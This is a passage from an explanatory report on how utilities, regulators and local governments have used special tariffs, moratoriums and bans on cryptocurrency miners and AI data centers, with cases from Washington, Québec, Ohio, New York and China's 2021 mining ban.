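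2. They argued that the rate took their property without due process. The court replied that the Constitution doesn't protect a customer's profits or investments from a higher rate. The rule against "confiscatory" rates protects regulated utilities, which a government might force to sell too cheaply, and not their customers.
3. They complained about the procedure. Here the Ninth Circuit corrected the lower court and held that customers of Washington's public utilities do have a protected interest in rates that are not arbitrary. But the utility had given notice, held eleven public hearings and taken comments, and that was sufficient.
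4. They invoked a section of the Federal Power Act that requires fair rates from utilities with federal licenses. The court held that federal regulators enforce that section and that customers can't sue under it.

An AI company that challenged a special rate in federal court would face the same obstacles, as long as the utility had held hearings and could give reasons. But the ruling is a memorandum, which generally doesn't bind later courts, and it left open at least one claim under state law. It also concerns a public utility that sets its own rates. Most Americans buy power from private utilities, whose rates a state commission has to approve, and the argument over the fairness of those rates takes place before the commission.

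### Data centers join the miners' class

Local utilities soon treated data centers the same way. In Douglas County, next to Chelan, commissioners considered raising miners' rates by 20% at once and then by 10% every six months for five years (Kneedler, 2020, *Washington County to Vote on Cryptomining Utility Rate Hike*). Rates for the county's two large data centers would have risen by 10% at once and then by 5% on the same schedule. Compounded, these increases would have tripled miners' rates and raised the data centers' by about 80%. A revised proposal dropped the 20% jump for miners.

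Chelan went further in 2023 and moved data centers into the miners' class, Rate 36. A manager explained the decision in KPQ's *Chelan PUD Delays Cryptocurrency Rate Hike Second Time In 2023* (2023): "They do look the same on our system." The 2018 staff report had stressed the differences between the two. Both views can be right, because a data center is less likely to leave than a miner but puts the same steady load on the wires while it stays.

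The combined class pays production cost, about 3 cents, until its members together use 10 MW. After that, they pay a blended price that includes market power. KPQ's *Chelan PUD Changes Rates For Bitcoin Miners and Data Centers* estimated that this price would be about 6 cents. Members also pay for at least 90% of the power they are authorized to use, leave a deposit of up to three monthly bills, and lose power first in an emergency. Together they were using only about 9 MW, and a single large AI site would use many times that. The American Public Power Association reports a limit of 3 MW per connection, which effectively excludes such sites from the class, so its rates would not apply to them.

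### Québec puts a price on usefulness

Miners had asked Hydro-Québec, Québec's government-owned utility, for several thousand megawatts. In June 2018, the utility asked the province's energy regulator for special terms for miners, and the New York order and Chelan's server-farm rate became exhibits in the case.

The regulator limited miners' electricity use more by capping the amount available than by raising the price (Régie de l'énergie, 2019). It created a separate customer class for miners and reserved 300 MW for them, on top of the 368 MW already under contract. Miners who received power from the new block had to cut their use by 95% for up to 300 hours each winter, when electric heating pushes demand to its peak. The regulator rejected Hydro-Québec's plan to auction the block. Instead, it let miners pay the same energy price as other businesses and scored applicants on jobs, total wages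 and investment per megawatt, worth 30 points each, and on reusing the machines' heat, worth 10. Miners paid 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for unauthorized use.

In *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (February 2026), Hydro-Québec proposed charging data centers above 5 MW an average of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice what large customers pay now, and miners 19.5 cents. Existing data centers would move to the new rate over five years and existing miners over three. Miners use only about 115 MW, and Hydro-Québec expects no growth, but it expects data centers' peak demand to grow from 200 MW to about 1,000 MW by 2035.

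Differences in the cost of serving them can't easily explain, alone, why miners should pay 50% more than data centers. Miners are easier to switch off at the winter peak, which should make them cheaper to serve. Hydro-Québec's reasons include the "limited economic benefits" of mining and the prices charged elsewhere in North America. Power Advisory (2026), a consultancy working for a group of companies in the case, argues that the proposal departs from the way Québec has allocated costs. Its clients would pay the new rates, but the proposal itself largely supports this argument.

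Google and other companies opposed Hydro-Québec at a public hearing in October (BNN Bloomberg, *Hydro-Quebec to face off against industry actors like Google*, 2026). Later that month, a Québec judge struck down two government decrees that backed the increases, holding that the government may express its concerns to the regulator but can't impose an outcome (BNN Bloomberg, *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling*, 2026). Hydro-Québec did not withdraw its request to the regulator. The Québec government lost because it had tried to settle the matter before the regulator ruled. Grant PUD, by contrast, won its case partly because it had held hearings and documented its reasons.

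### AEP Ohio's minimum bill

In May 2024, AEP Ohio, a private utility with 1.5 million customers, proposed special terms for data centers above 25 MW and cryptocurrency miners above 1 MW in a single regulatory case. Data center demand in central Ohio had grown from about 100 MW in 2020 to 600 MW in 2024, and the company expected it to reach 5,000 MW by 2030. Developers had inquired about more than 30,000 MW, according to company testimony described in Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. AEP Ohio had stopped signing new agreements with data centers in central Ohio in March 2023.

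The state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), issued its order in July 2025. A new data center above 25 MW has to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it subscribes to, for up to 12 years:

billed demand = the larger of (actual demand) and (0.85 × subscribed demand)

A company that subscribes to 100 MW and uses 60 MW pays for the minimum of 85 MW. At an illustrative $10 per kW, it pays $850,000 a month instead of $600,000. If it uses 90 MW, it pays for 90 MW. A company that expects to use 60 MW can subscribe to about 70 MW without paying for capacity it doesn't use, so the rule mainly penalizes companies that reserve far more than they need. The order also includes a four-year ramp-up, fees for leaving early, and a requirement that customers prove they can pay. Existing sites keep their old terms unless they expand by more than the threshold.

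Rider A collects the entire cost of an upgrade before construction starts, while Ohio's tariff collects it over time. One reason may be that a village can identify the miner who needs a new substation, whereas a high-voltage line into central Ohio serves many customers. Ohio's approach leaves more risk with the public. Suppose a line costs $400 million and the utility recovers the cost in equal annual amounts over 40 years. If the data centers close after 12 years and nobody replaces them, other customers will have to pay most of the remaining $280 million.

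The technology companies wanted different terms and signed a rival settlement in October 2024. The signatories included Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Sidecat (a Meta company) and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group (PUCO, 2025). The Ohio Blockchain Council also signed, which put miners on the same side as the largest technology companies. Their settlement applied to all heavy users of electricity and called for an investigation of quicker ways to relieve the grid, such as storage. AEP Ohio filed its own settlement two weeks later, with the support of the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart.

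The coalition objected most strongly to the singling out of one industry. A steel mill that reserved 100 MW and used 60 could leave the same lines unused, and a tariff can define its customers by what they use, as Rider A does. AEP Ohio answered that data centers are unusual in their size, in how suddenly they add load and in how far their use can fall short of what they contracted for. With 30,000 MW of inquiries, they accounted for nearly all the risk in central Ohio, so a broader rule would have protected households about equally well only if its financial terms had been as strict. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the consumer advocate, thought the rival plan's terms were weaker. Its *Quick Facts* asserts that the plan would have put more costs on household bills. The advocate had signed AEP Ohio's settlement and was defending its own side, but PUCO also found that AEP Ohio's version did better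 at charging costs to the customers who caused them.

### The spread of large-load tariffs

In 2021, Idaho Power applied for a separate rate schedule for "speculative" high-density customers, meaning large miners (Idaho Public Utilities Commission, *Order No. 35550*, 2022). From 2025, the new rules mostly covered data centers and had much higher thresholds.

| Place and date | Who is covered | Main terms | Source |
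|---|---|---|---|
| New York municipal utilities, 2018 | Dense loads above 0.3 MW | Own power charge, upgrades paid upfront, two-month deposit | New York Public Service Commission |
| Chelan County, 2023 | Miners and data centers, up to 3 MW per connection | Market power above 10 MW combined, 90% minimum | KPQ; American Public Power Association |
| Georgia Power, January 2025 | New customers above 100 MW | Customer pays for upgrades on site and upstream; contracts up to 15 years; minimum bills allowed | Power Magazine |
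| Texas, June 2025 | Loads above 75 MW | Contribution to connection costs; remote disconnection in emergencies | Power Magazine |
| AEP Ohio, July 2025 | New data centers above 25 MW | 85% minimum for up to 12 years; exit fees | Power Magazine |
| Hydro-Québec, proposed February 2026 | Data centers above 5 MW; all miners | 13 and 19.5 Canadian cents per kWh | Hydro-Québec |

Besides setting payments, the Texas law, Senate Bill 6, applies the same connection standards to every large load and requires equipment that can cut the load off remotely when the grid is short of power. Washington's utilities had put miners last in line for power for a similar reason. The Texas rule is harder for AI companies to meet than for miners, who can switch off far more easily.

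Power Magazine reported that by July 2025 South Carolina, Utah, Minnesota, Illinois and New Jersey had also adopted or were considering special rules for large loads. We Energies in Wisconsin had proposed a tariff for customers of at least 500 MW, and a California bill would have required one for data centers. These rules differ a lot (Georgia's allows minimum bills, for instance, while Ohio's requires them), so the number of states with a "large-load tariff" would be a poor measure of how well households are protected.

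Federal regulators have focused on transmission. Some data centers connect directly to a power plant, which may let them avoid paying for the wider grid even if they rely on it for backup. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, opened proceedings on how much such sites should pay. It also rejected one such arrangement between Amazon and the owner of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The two companies then rewrote their contract so that Amazon would buy the power through the grid. The PRICE Act would go further than any of the tariffs by requiring large data centers to generate their own power.

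### What "full cost" means

After the Ohio decision, the Data Center Coalition told Power Magazine that the industry "is committed to paying its full cost of service." But utilities can calculate that cost in at least two ways. In the invented village, the miner owes $119,000 at average cost and $162,000 at the cost of the additional power, and could claim to have paid the full cost either way. Rider A uses the second method for power. A pledge that doesn't name a method leaves open who pays the $43,000 difference. If the company leaves early, the utility can enforce a minimum bill backed by a deposit, but not such a pledge.

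Even a strict tariff covers only the costs of the utility that writes it. Rider A protects the village's customers from the cost of buying the miner's power, but if miners raise the regional market price, those customers still pay more for their own. The same gap is much larger in PJM, which includes Ohio. AEP Ohio's 85% minimum makes data centers pay for lines built for them but doesn't directly affect PJM's capacity price. When the first big increase in that price took effect in June 2025, the supply part of many Ohio customers' electricity prices rose by 10% to 35%, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel. PUCO approved the tariff five weeks later. The tariff could still help indirectly if the minimum bill discourages speculative projects and PJM lowers its demand forecast.

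Tariffs have been better at getting utilities to connect new customers than at satisfying the public. Chelan's board stopped taking miners' applications in March 2018 and then had its staff write a rate, and PUCO ordered AEP Ohio to lift its freeze on data centers as soon as possible. Chelan's utility manager told KPQ that most written comments on its 2023 rates were supportive, but the county had only 9 MW of miners and data centers. After its success in Ohio, the state's consumer advocate warned about water use, the small number of permanent jobs and the cost of local wires. The tariff doesn't address water use or jobs. It also didn't end the argument over PJM's capacity auctions, which was still going on in November 2026.

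## Bans and moratoriums on new sites

Under a special tariff, miners and data centers can still open, but they pay more. A moratorium blocks new sites temporarily, usually until officials have written rules for them, while a ban blocks them until it is repealed.

### How a halt works in law

A large computing site needs several permissions before it can open, and a government can stop it by withholding any one of them:

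- Zoning: a city or county decides what companies may build and where. Edmond, Oklahoma, currently accepts no rezoning or building-permit applications for data centers, as Greenwood reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).
- Environmental permits: a state agency has to approve a site's air emissions, its effects on wetlands and some of its water use. If the agency stops processing applications, a project can stall even where the town wants it.
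- Grid connection: a utility, or the government that directs it, can refuse to supply new sites. Chelan PUD and AEP Ohio both did this before they introduced their tariffs.
- Ballot measures: voters can ban data centers, reject a rezoning or require a public vote on each large project. Some measures are only advisory.

American towns and counties have only the powers their state gives them, so whether they can impose a moratorium depends on the state. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveyed the law in all 50 states and found 13 that expressly allow local moratoriums and two, Pennsylvania and Virginia, that prohibit them. In many of the others, local governments rely on their general zoning powers. Virginia's rule goes back to 1975, when the state's Supreme Court struck down Fairfax County's freeze on development applications because no statute had authorized it. Loudoun County, the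 largest data center market in the world, therefore concluded that it couldn't impose a moratorium. Instead, it ended the automatic right to build data centers and now requires special approval for each one.

Where the power to impose a moratorium exists, courts usually ask only whether a reasonable legislature could have thought the pause was justified. They are stricter about procedure, and a town can lose because it skipped a required hearing or passed a resolution where state law requires an ordinance.

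Bommarito recommends that a moratorium end on a fixed date or when permanent rules take effect, whichever comes first. Courts most often uphold moratoriums of six months to a year. The council can extend or repeal the moratorium, a judge can strike it down, and in some states the legislature can override (preempt) it.

### Plattsburgh's 18 months

Plattsburgh's city council voted unanimously in 2018 to stop new cryptocurrency operations for 18 months. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Plattsburgh halts cryptocurrency mining* describes a packed meeting where a manufacturer with nearly 500 local workers said its electricity bill had gone up by $22,000 in a month, and a man who lived across the street from a mine complained about the noise of its fans. A cybersecurity lecturer argued against the moratorium, warning that 18 months was "a lifetime on the internet" and that technology companies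 would conclude they weren't welcome.

The moratorium stopped the problem from growing while the city looked for a solution, but it couldn't lower anyone's bill, because the existing mines kept running. The council could lift it as soon as it found a solution, and Rider A, the tariff that makes miners pay for the extra power they need, largely provided one. Coinmint, which operated mines at both of the city's sites, also offered to shut down for a few days whenever the city was about to use up its cheap hydropower, and those shutdowns would have done more for bills that winter than the moratorium did.

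### New York's 2022 mining law

On November 22, 2022, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on cryptocurrency mining, which applied only to air permits for power plants that burned fossil fuels to supply miners on the same site. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) could not issue or renew these permits for two years. Miners who bought power from the grid, like those in Plattsburgh, could continue and even expand.

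The law also exempted plants that had already applied for permits. Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation's Air Permit* names two, Greenidge on Seneca Lake and Digihost's plant in North Tonawanda. They were the two gas-fired mines that residents complained about most. The North Tonawanda plant had used at most 4% of its annual capacity under its previous owner, but it began running day and night under Digihost. North Tonawanda adopted its own two-year moratorium on mining in July 2024.

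DEC was supposed to complete a study of mining's effects by November 2023, a year before the moratorium ended. In October 2024, Earthjustice complained that there was still no study (*New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month*, 2024), and the moratorium expired the next month without one. DEC published a draft in May 2025. Reinvent Albany (2025), a group that campaigns for open government, reported that in October 2025 environmental organizations were still urging DEC to finish the study.

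According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025), DEC found public information on 11 cryptocurrency operations in the state. It estimated that they emit three million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, but it had to assume that all of them mined by proof of work and ran at full capacity, because miners don't have to report their electricity use. The draft lists options ranging from reporting requirements to an outright ban. It appeared six months after the end of the moratorium that was meant to give the state time to choose among them.

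The law may have discouraged other companies from turning old gas plants into cryptocurrency mines, though nobody knows how many would have tried. But it didn't close any existing mine, and it produced no new rules before it expired.

### The Greenidge permit

The state had more leverage over Greenidge through its climate law, which isn't specific to cryptocurrency. The plant was idle from 2011 to 2016 and later ran only when the grid needed extra power. After it switched to mining, its emissions rose from about 472,000 tons in 2020 to nearly 800,000 in 2023, according to Earthjustice, which represents the plant's opponents.

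In June 2022, DEC refused to renew the plant's air permit because it did not comply with the climate law (WSKG, *Environmental regulator denies Greenidge Generation's air permits over cryptocurrency mining*, 2022). An administrative judge agreed in 2023, and DEC confirmed the refusal in May 2024. That November, a state trial court held that DEC could refuse permits on climate grounds, but it overturned this refusal and sent the case back. Greenidge appealed, and the two sides settled in November 2025. The appeal ended in February 2026 (Climate Litigation Database, *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*).

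The settlement requires Greenidge to cut its permitted emissions by 44% by 2030 and its actual emissions by 25%, according to the Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* (2025). If both percentages lead to the same limit, the plant had been emitting only about three-quarters of what its permit allowed, so part of the 44% cut covers emissions it wasn't producing. Opponents objected in Earthjustice's *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* that the plant could run for at least five more years. It had also run throughout the three years of proceedings.

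A company that wants to burn gas on site to power an AI data center in New York faces the same climate law. The trial court's ruling suggests that the state can use the law against such a company. But because Greenidge dropped its appeal, no higher court has confirmed this.

### From mining to data centers in New York

In 2026, Anna Kelles, the State Assembly member who led the campaign for the 2022 mining law, introduced a bill on data centers. According to MultiState, a company that tracks legislation, she and Senator Liz Krueger proposed halting all data center construction for up to three years while state agencies wrote rules to protect other electricity customers.

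The legislature settled on a shorter halt as part of a larger bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act (A11560). The bill passed on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Hochul had said in May that she wasn't considering a "flat-out moratorium". In July, she ordered a narrower moratorium without signing or vetoing the bill, and then made her moratorium a centerpiece of her reelection campaign. *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the size of the 30 projects then awaiting approval helped change her mind.

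The law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) compares Hochul's Executive Order 62 with the bill. The table adds the mining law to this comparison.

| | Mining law, 2022 | Executive Order 62, July 2026 | A11560, passed June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Fossil-fueled plants that supply miners on site | Data centers that use or can use 50 MW or more | Data centers of 20 MW or more |
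| What stops | New and renewed air permits | Environmental permits that DEC has discretion to refuse | State permits |
| Main exceptions | Applications already filed | Applications DEC had judged complete; sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Projects already under construction; the same types of site |
| When it ends | November 22, 2024 | When the state finishes an environmental study | After one year |

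The order doesn't affect local permits or the routine permits that DEC must grant to anyone who meets the conditions, so a project that needs only these can go ahead at any size. A company can also avoid the order by keeping its site below 50 MW. Kelles welcomed the order in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* but argued that sites between 20 and 50 MW can still have significant effects. The bill would also create a separate class of electricity rates for data centers, while the order only directs officials to consider ways to protect other customers.

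Law firms disagree about how long the order lasts. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* calls it a one-year moratorium. Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the governor's office spoke of up to one year, but the order itself contains no such limit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) adds that the order sets no deadline for the study either. The order does set deadlines for other work, including a conference on grid connections by the end of 2026 and a white paper on the same subject by February 12, 2027.

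This makes a late study matter much more than it did for mining. The mining moratorium had a fixed end date and expired without waiting for the study, whereas a delay under Executive Order 62 prolongs the pause on data centers. DEC took 30 months to publish even a draft on mining, and a study of data centers that took as long would extend the pause to January 2029. The Department of Public Service is responsible this time, and it may well be faster than DEC, since the governor has publicly promised a year. Hochul or a successor could also withdraw the order at any time. But developers can't count on the pause ending in July 2027, and Kelles's statement specifically praises it for lasting until the state has finished its review. The review was still under way in December 2026, according to *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.

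Greenidge may be an early test of the order. The company, now called Vulcan, wants another 200 MW from the grid to become a data center. DEC would not say whether the order applies and said it had received no new application for the change of use (Misdary (2026), *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*). By November, the company was exploring a first AI facility of only 14 MW (*What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026)). That facility would be well below the order's threshold, though the site as a whole might not be.

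### Maine and the other states

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on data centers. The bill would have stopped new approvals for data centers above 20 MW while a council studied their effects, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature later passed the first statewide moratorium to take effect, so both states have been called the first.

Most moratorium bills in other states failed earlier. *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that Virginia's was defeated, New Hampshire's lost a vote, and Oklahoma's and Georgia's ran out of time. South Dakota's legislature dropped two moratorium bills and instead passed a law that prevents the state from limiting local governments' authority over data centers. McGuireWoods considers all this a sign of a lasting shift against data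 centers. The firm sells lobbying and legal advice to data center developers, so it has a reason to warn them, but it was right to say that New York might follow.

Sources count these bills differently, probably mainly because they define a moratorium differently. MultiState found 14 bills in 11 states early in the year, WilmerHale mentions ten in six states, and Jones Day counts at least 14 states. WilmerHale counts bills that resemble US Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium, whereas Jones Day includes "similar restrictions." The bills that MultiState and McGuireWoods name come from 12 states. Reaching 14 would require adding a draft that Wisconsin lawmakers circulated and Oregon's one-year suspension of a tax break for new data centers, so about a dozen is a fair count of the states that considered a real moratorium. Sanders's bill has little chance in Congress, according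 to Jones Day.

### Counting the local moratoriums

Local governments have gone much further than the states. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centers. Nationwide counts range from about 100 to over 500 (Bommarito; Jones Day; Chang, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, 2026; Georgetown Climate Center, *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*; ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026).

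| Date (2026) | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 222 | Moratoriums on data centers, solar, wind and battery storage | Bommarito |
| June | Over 300 | Temporary and permanent data center bans since 2023 | Chang |
| July | Over 100 | Municipalities that adopted or considered a moratorium | Jones Day |
| August | Over 530 | Local laws that ban or restrict data centers | Georgetown Climate Center, citing Heatmap |
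| October | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban | ABC 10 News San Diego |

The August figure is higher than the October one because it includes laws that restrict data centers without stopping them, and one town can have several laws. Jones Day's figure is best read as a minimum. The October count is the most useful for measuring halts because it is the latest and excludes proposals. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counts 26 in California since June, but that includes non-binding resolutions and proposals.

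These nearly 500 places are a little over 1% of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. Most of the others have probably never had a developer ask to build a data center, so the share must be higher among places where the industry wants to build. The number of moratoriums has also grown very fast. Of the 213 that Bommarito dates, 130 come from the first four months of 2026, compared with 59 from all of 2025.

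Most of these are temporary. In October, the city council in Memphis, Tennessee, split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium, then passed a 135-day one 7–5. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August and was still debating its zoning rules in November. But extensions can make a pause much longer than planned. Edmond recently extended its moratorium to June 2027.

Many local governments now restrict data centers before a developer proposes one. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10, 2026, with no such project on file. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes the same pattern from Alaska to Florida. Plattsburgh acted only after cryptocurrency mines had raised residents' electricity bills, but Boise could learn from other places' experience. As a result, AI companies can lose access to a place before they have a chance to negotiate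 with its government.

### The November 2026 ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centers and chose the more restrictive side in 40 of them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found that 21 were in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright. Four others banned those that use more than 25 MW, the size at which AEP Ohio's tariff starts to require a minimum bill. The tariff was sixteen months old by then and clearly hadn't made such sites welcome across the state.

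The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers.

Other totals are compatible with this one. By the day after the vote, Ballotpedia, an online guide to elections, had counted 47 measures decided in 2026, 46 of them in favor of tighter control (reported by Greenwood). That total includes six votes earlier in the year, all of which apparently went against data centers. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, used the count in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centers. Mahoney exaggerates in writing that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory, and one in Wisconsin only requires voter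 approval for projects that cost more than $450 million.

Forty out of 41 is a lopsided result, but these towns are not a random sample. Citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so the votes mostly took place where opponents had already organized. Still, 77% of all votes went against data centers, which suggests that opposition went well beyond the organizers. With margins this large, a different turnout would probably not have changed the results. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans also supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

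Ballot bans may also last longer than council moratoriums. A moratorium usually has an end date and leads to new zoning rules, which can allow data centers again, while Piqua's ban does not lead to new rules.

### Do governments treat miners and AI alike?

A few governments have decided on halts for both industries, which gives a more direct comparison than two separate disputes.

British Columbia was much harder on miners than on AI projects. In December 2022, its government told BC Hydro, the publicly owned utility, to stop connecting new mining sites for 18 months, saying that mining used a great deal of power and created few jobs. Conifex, a forestry company that had planned its own mining sites, challenged the order in court and lost in 2024. In 2025, the province moved to make the ban on new connections permanent. It chose to let AI projects compete for 300 MW every two years, and other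 data centers for 100 MW. This treats AI as useful enough to deserve some power, but 300 MW can supply only about three typical AI sites.

In June 2025, Norway's government announced plans to temporarily ban new data centers that mine cryptocurrency with the most power-intensive methods. The ban would not cover AI data centers. The government gave much the same reason as British Columbia, that mining brings few jobs and little income to the places that host it.

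New York's halt on data centers is broader than its halt on crypto mining. The state never stopped miners from using grid power, while Executive Order 62 applies to large data centers whatever their source of power. The order's definition covers any building that houses computing equipment to process data, so it probably includes large mines too. The data center halt is broader mostly because the industry is larger. In its mining study, the state could identify only 11 operations. In May 2026, data centers were requesting nearly 12 GW from New York's grid, more than 8 GW of which they had requested in 2025.

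When a government directly compares the two industries, it tends to favor AI because it expects more jobs and more useful output. Hydro-Québec's proposal to charge miners 50% more than data centers fits this pattern. But AI companies can face wider restrictions than miners did, because their demand is much larger. Three or four governments are too few to show how often one consideration outweighs the other.

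### The case against moratoriums

Critics argue that moratoriums are crude, because a town can limit noise or support a tariff to address worries about bills without turning away a project that might cause neither problem. Melissa Birchard, who wrote the Georgetown Climate Center's brief, calls moratoriums "a blunt policy instrument" and recommends that states and developers address complaints earlier, for instance by disclosing more and consulting residents. Towns with moratoriums also give up property taxes and construction work. Hochul herself worried in May that a moratorium would make New York "inhospitable" to a growing industry, and President Trump criticized her order as harmful to the US economy.

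Local bans and moratoriums are also poorly suited to addressing the regional capacity price, the biggest grievance in PJM. A town there that bans data centers still pays that price, which falls only if the projects are dropped altogether rather than moved to another town on the same grid. So far, bans have affected few projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, about 6% of the 38 GW due to come online in 2027. This is partly because many towns act before anyone proposes a project. Bans may also deter some developers from ever applying, which this count would miss.

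Moratoriums can also make power scarcer. Bommarito found county moratoriums in Iowa, Indiana and Colorado that cover data centers together with solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage. Blocking new supply along with new demand does little to reduce the pressure on power prices.

Many moratoriums are also poorly written. Bommarito analyzed the text of 348 and found that 59% don't define what they prohibit and 77% contain no exemptions. These faults create uncertainty for ordinary businesses with a server room and give developers something to sue over.

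The best defense of moratoriums is that officials need time. A county planning office that has never seen a 100 MW project can't write sensible rules in the few weeks it has to answer an application, and once it grants a permit, it may be unable to revoke it. WilmerHale, which represents companies in the industry, expects the rules that officials adopt during a pause to matter more to developers than the pause itself. The defense is convincing where officials use the pause to write rules, as they did in Plattsburgh, but weak where they let it expire without writing any, as New York State did with mining.

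### Lawsuits

WilmerHale describes three early lawsuits by data center developers, each based on a different legal theory.

Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium. A developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power. The commissioners repealed the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. No judge ruled on the argument, but the risk of a $100 million judgment was evidently enough to persuade a small county to repeal.

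In North Carolina, a company says it spent more than $11 million on a 750 MW project after Chatham County had confirmed that zoning allowed it. The company claims vested rights, which prevent a government from changing the rules for a developer who has already relied on its permission. In California, Imperial County passed its moratorium as an emergency measure, and a developer that wants to build the state's biggest data center there has challenged it in court. State law allows such a measure only if there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and the developer argues that local opposition isn't one. At a hearing in July, the judge pressed the county to say what irreparable harm it was trying to prevent.

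WilmerHale thinks early results may show that hastily adopted pauses are vulnerable. That is plausible, but the only completed case it cites comes from a state where counties had unusually weak powers. A city that has clear authority, holds its hearings and documents its reasons should do much better, as Grant PUD did with its special rate for miners.

Executive Order 62 also raises the question of whether a governor can suspend permit processing without a new law, which Davis Wright Tremaine considers unsettled. The question would matter much less if Hochul signed A11560, because a legislature has far clearer authority to change how the state issues permits. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported on December 2 that the bill was heading to the governor's desk and that lawmakers were rallying for her signature. In July, Hodgson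 Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* had said that a veto by the end of the year seemed likely.

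## Where computing goes after a ban

A ban can clear a province of mining machines and still save much less electricity than those machines used, because their owners can ship them somewhere else or find other work for them. Relocation leakage is the part of the saving that disappears because the activity moves:

leakage = extra electricity used elsewhere because of the ban ÷ electricity saved where the ban applies

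Leakage is the share of a ban's local energy savings that is offset by higher use elsewhere. If a ban cuts miners' electricity use by 100 MWh in one province but causes them to use an extra 40 MWh in another, leakage is 40% and global use falls by 60 MWh. Redeployment is putting equipment or sites to a different use after the first is banned or becomes unprofitable. China's 2021 mining ban is an example of relocation, while Ethereum's switch away from mining in 2022 left many miners with machines to redeploy.

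### China's 2021 ban

Before the ban, China had more mining than any other country, and about 90% of it was in four provinces. Many miners moved with the seasons, using hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan in the wet months and returning to coal-dependent Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia afterwards.

On 21 May 2021, a committee of China's State Council promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining. Within a month, four provinces had ordered mines to close, and Sichuan had told its electricity companies to stop supplying them. Bitcoin's worldwide hash rate fell from about 160 quintillion guesses per second in May to 57 quintillion on 27 June. It had risen to 194 quintillion by 21 December and reached a record 248 quintillion in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

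Mining recovered so quickly because fewer machines were sharing a fixed daily number of new bitcoins. By early July, 45% of the world's mining had stopped. Once the software adjusted the mining difficulty, each remaining machine earned about 1.8 times as many coins as before (1 ÷ 0.55). This gave anyone with spare power a strong reason to plug in the machines that Chinese miners could no longer run.

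Many of those machines went to the United States. Its share of the hash rate reached 35.4% at the end of August, more than double its April level (Mathis, 2021, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*). Kazakhstan had 18% that month but soon ran short of electricity. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes and pursued unregistered mines. By mid-2026, Kazakhstan had fallen to eleventh place.

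Reported mining in China fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% of the world total in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have built that many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many miners had kept working behind foreign internet addresses and later switched to Chinese ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the world's hash rate fell by 45%, almost exactly China's 44% share in May, so most Chinese machines must have been off in early July. Many of them probably came back on during the summer behind foreign addresses, so some of the mining recorded in other countries in August may have been in China.

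Mining in China has continued since. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put China's share at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 115 quintillion guesses per second, making it the third-largest mining country. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells services to miners and estimates each country's share from mining pools, machine sales and the software that machines run (Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). In October 2025, Luxor's estimate for China was 14.05%, or roughly 145 quintillion guesses per second (TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly*, 2025). ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that experts linked a decline in early 2026 to police raids in Xinjiang in December 2025.

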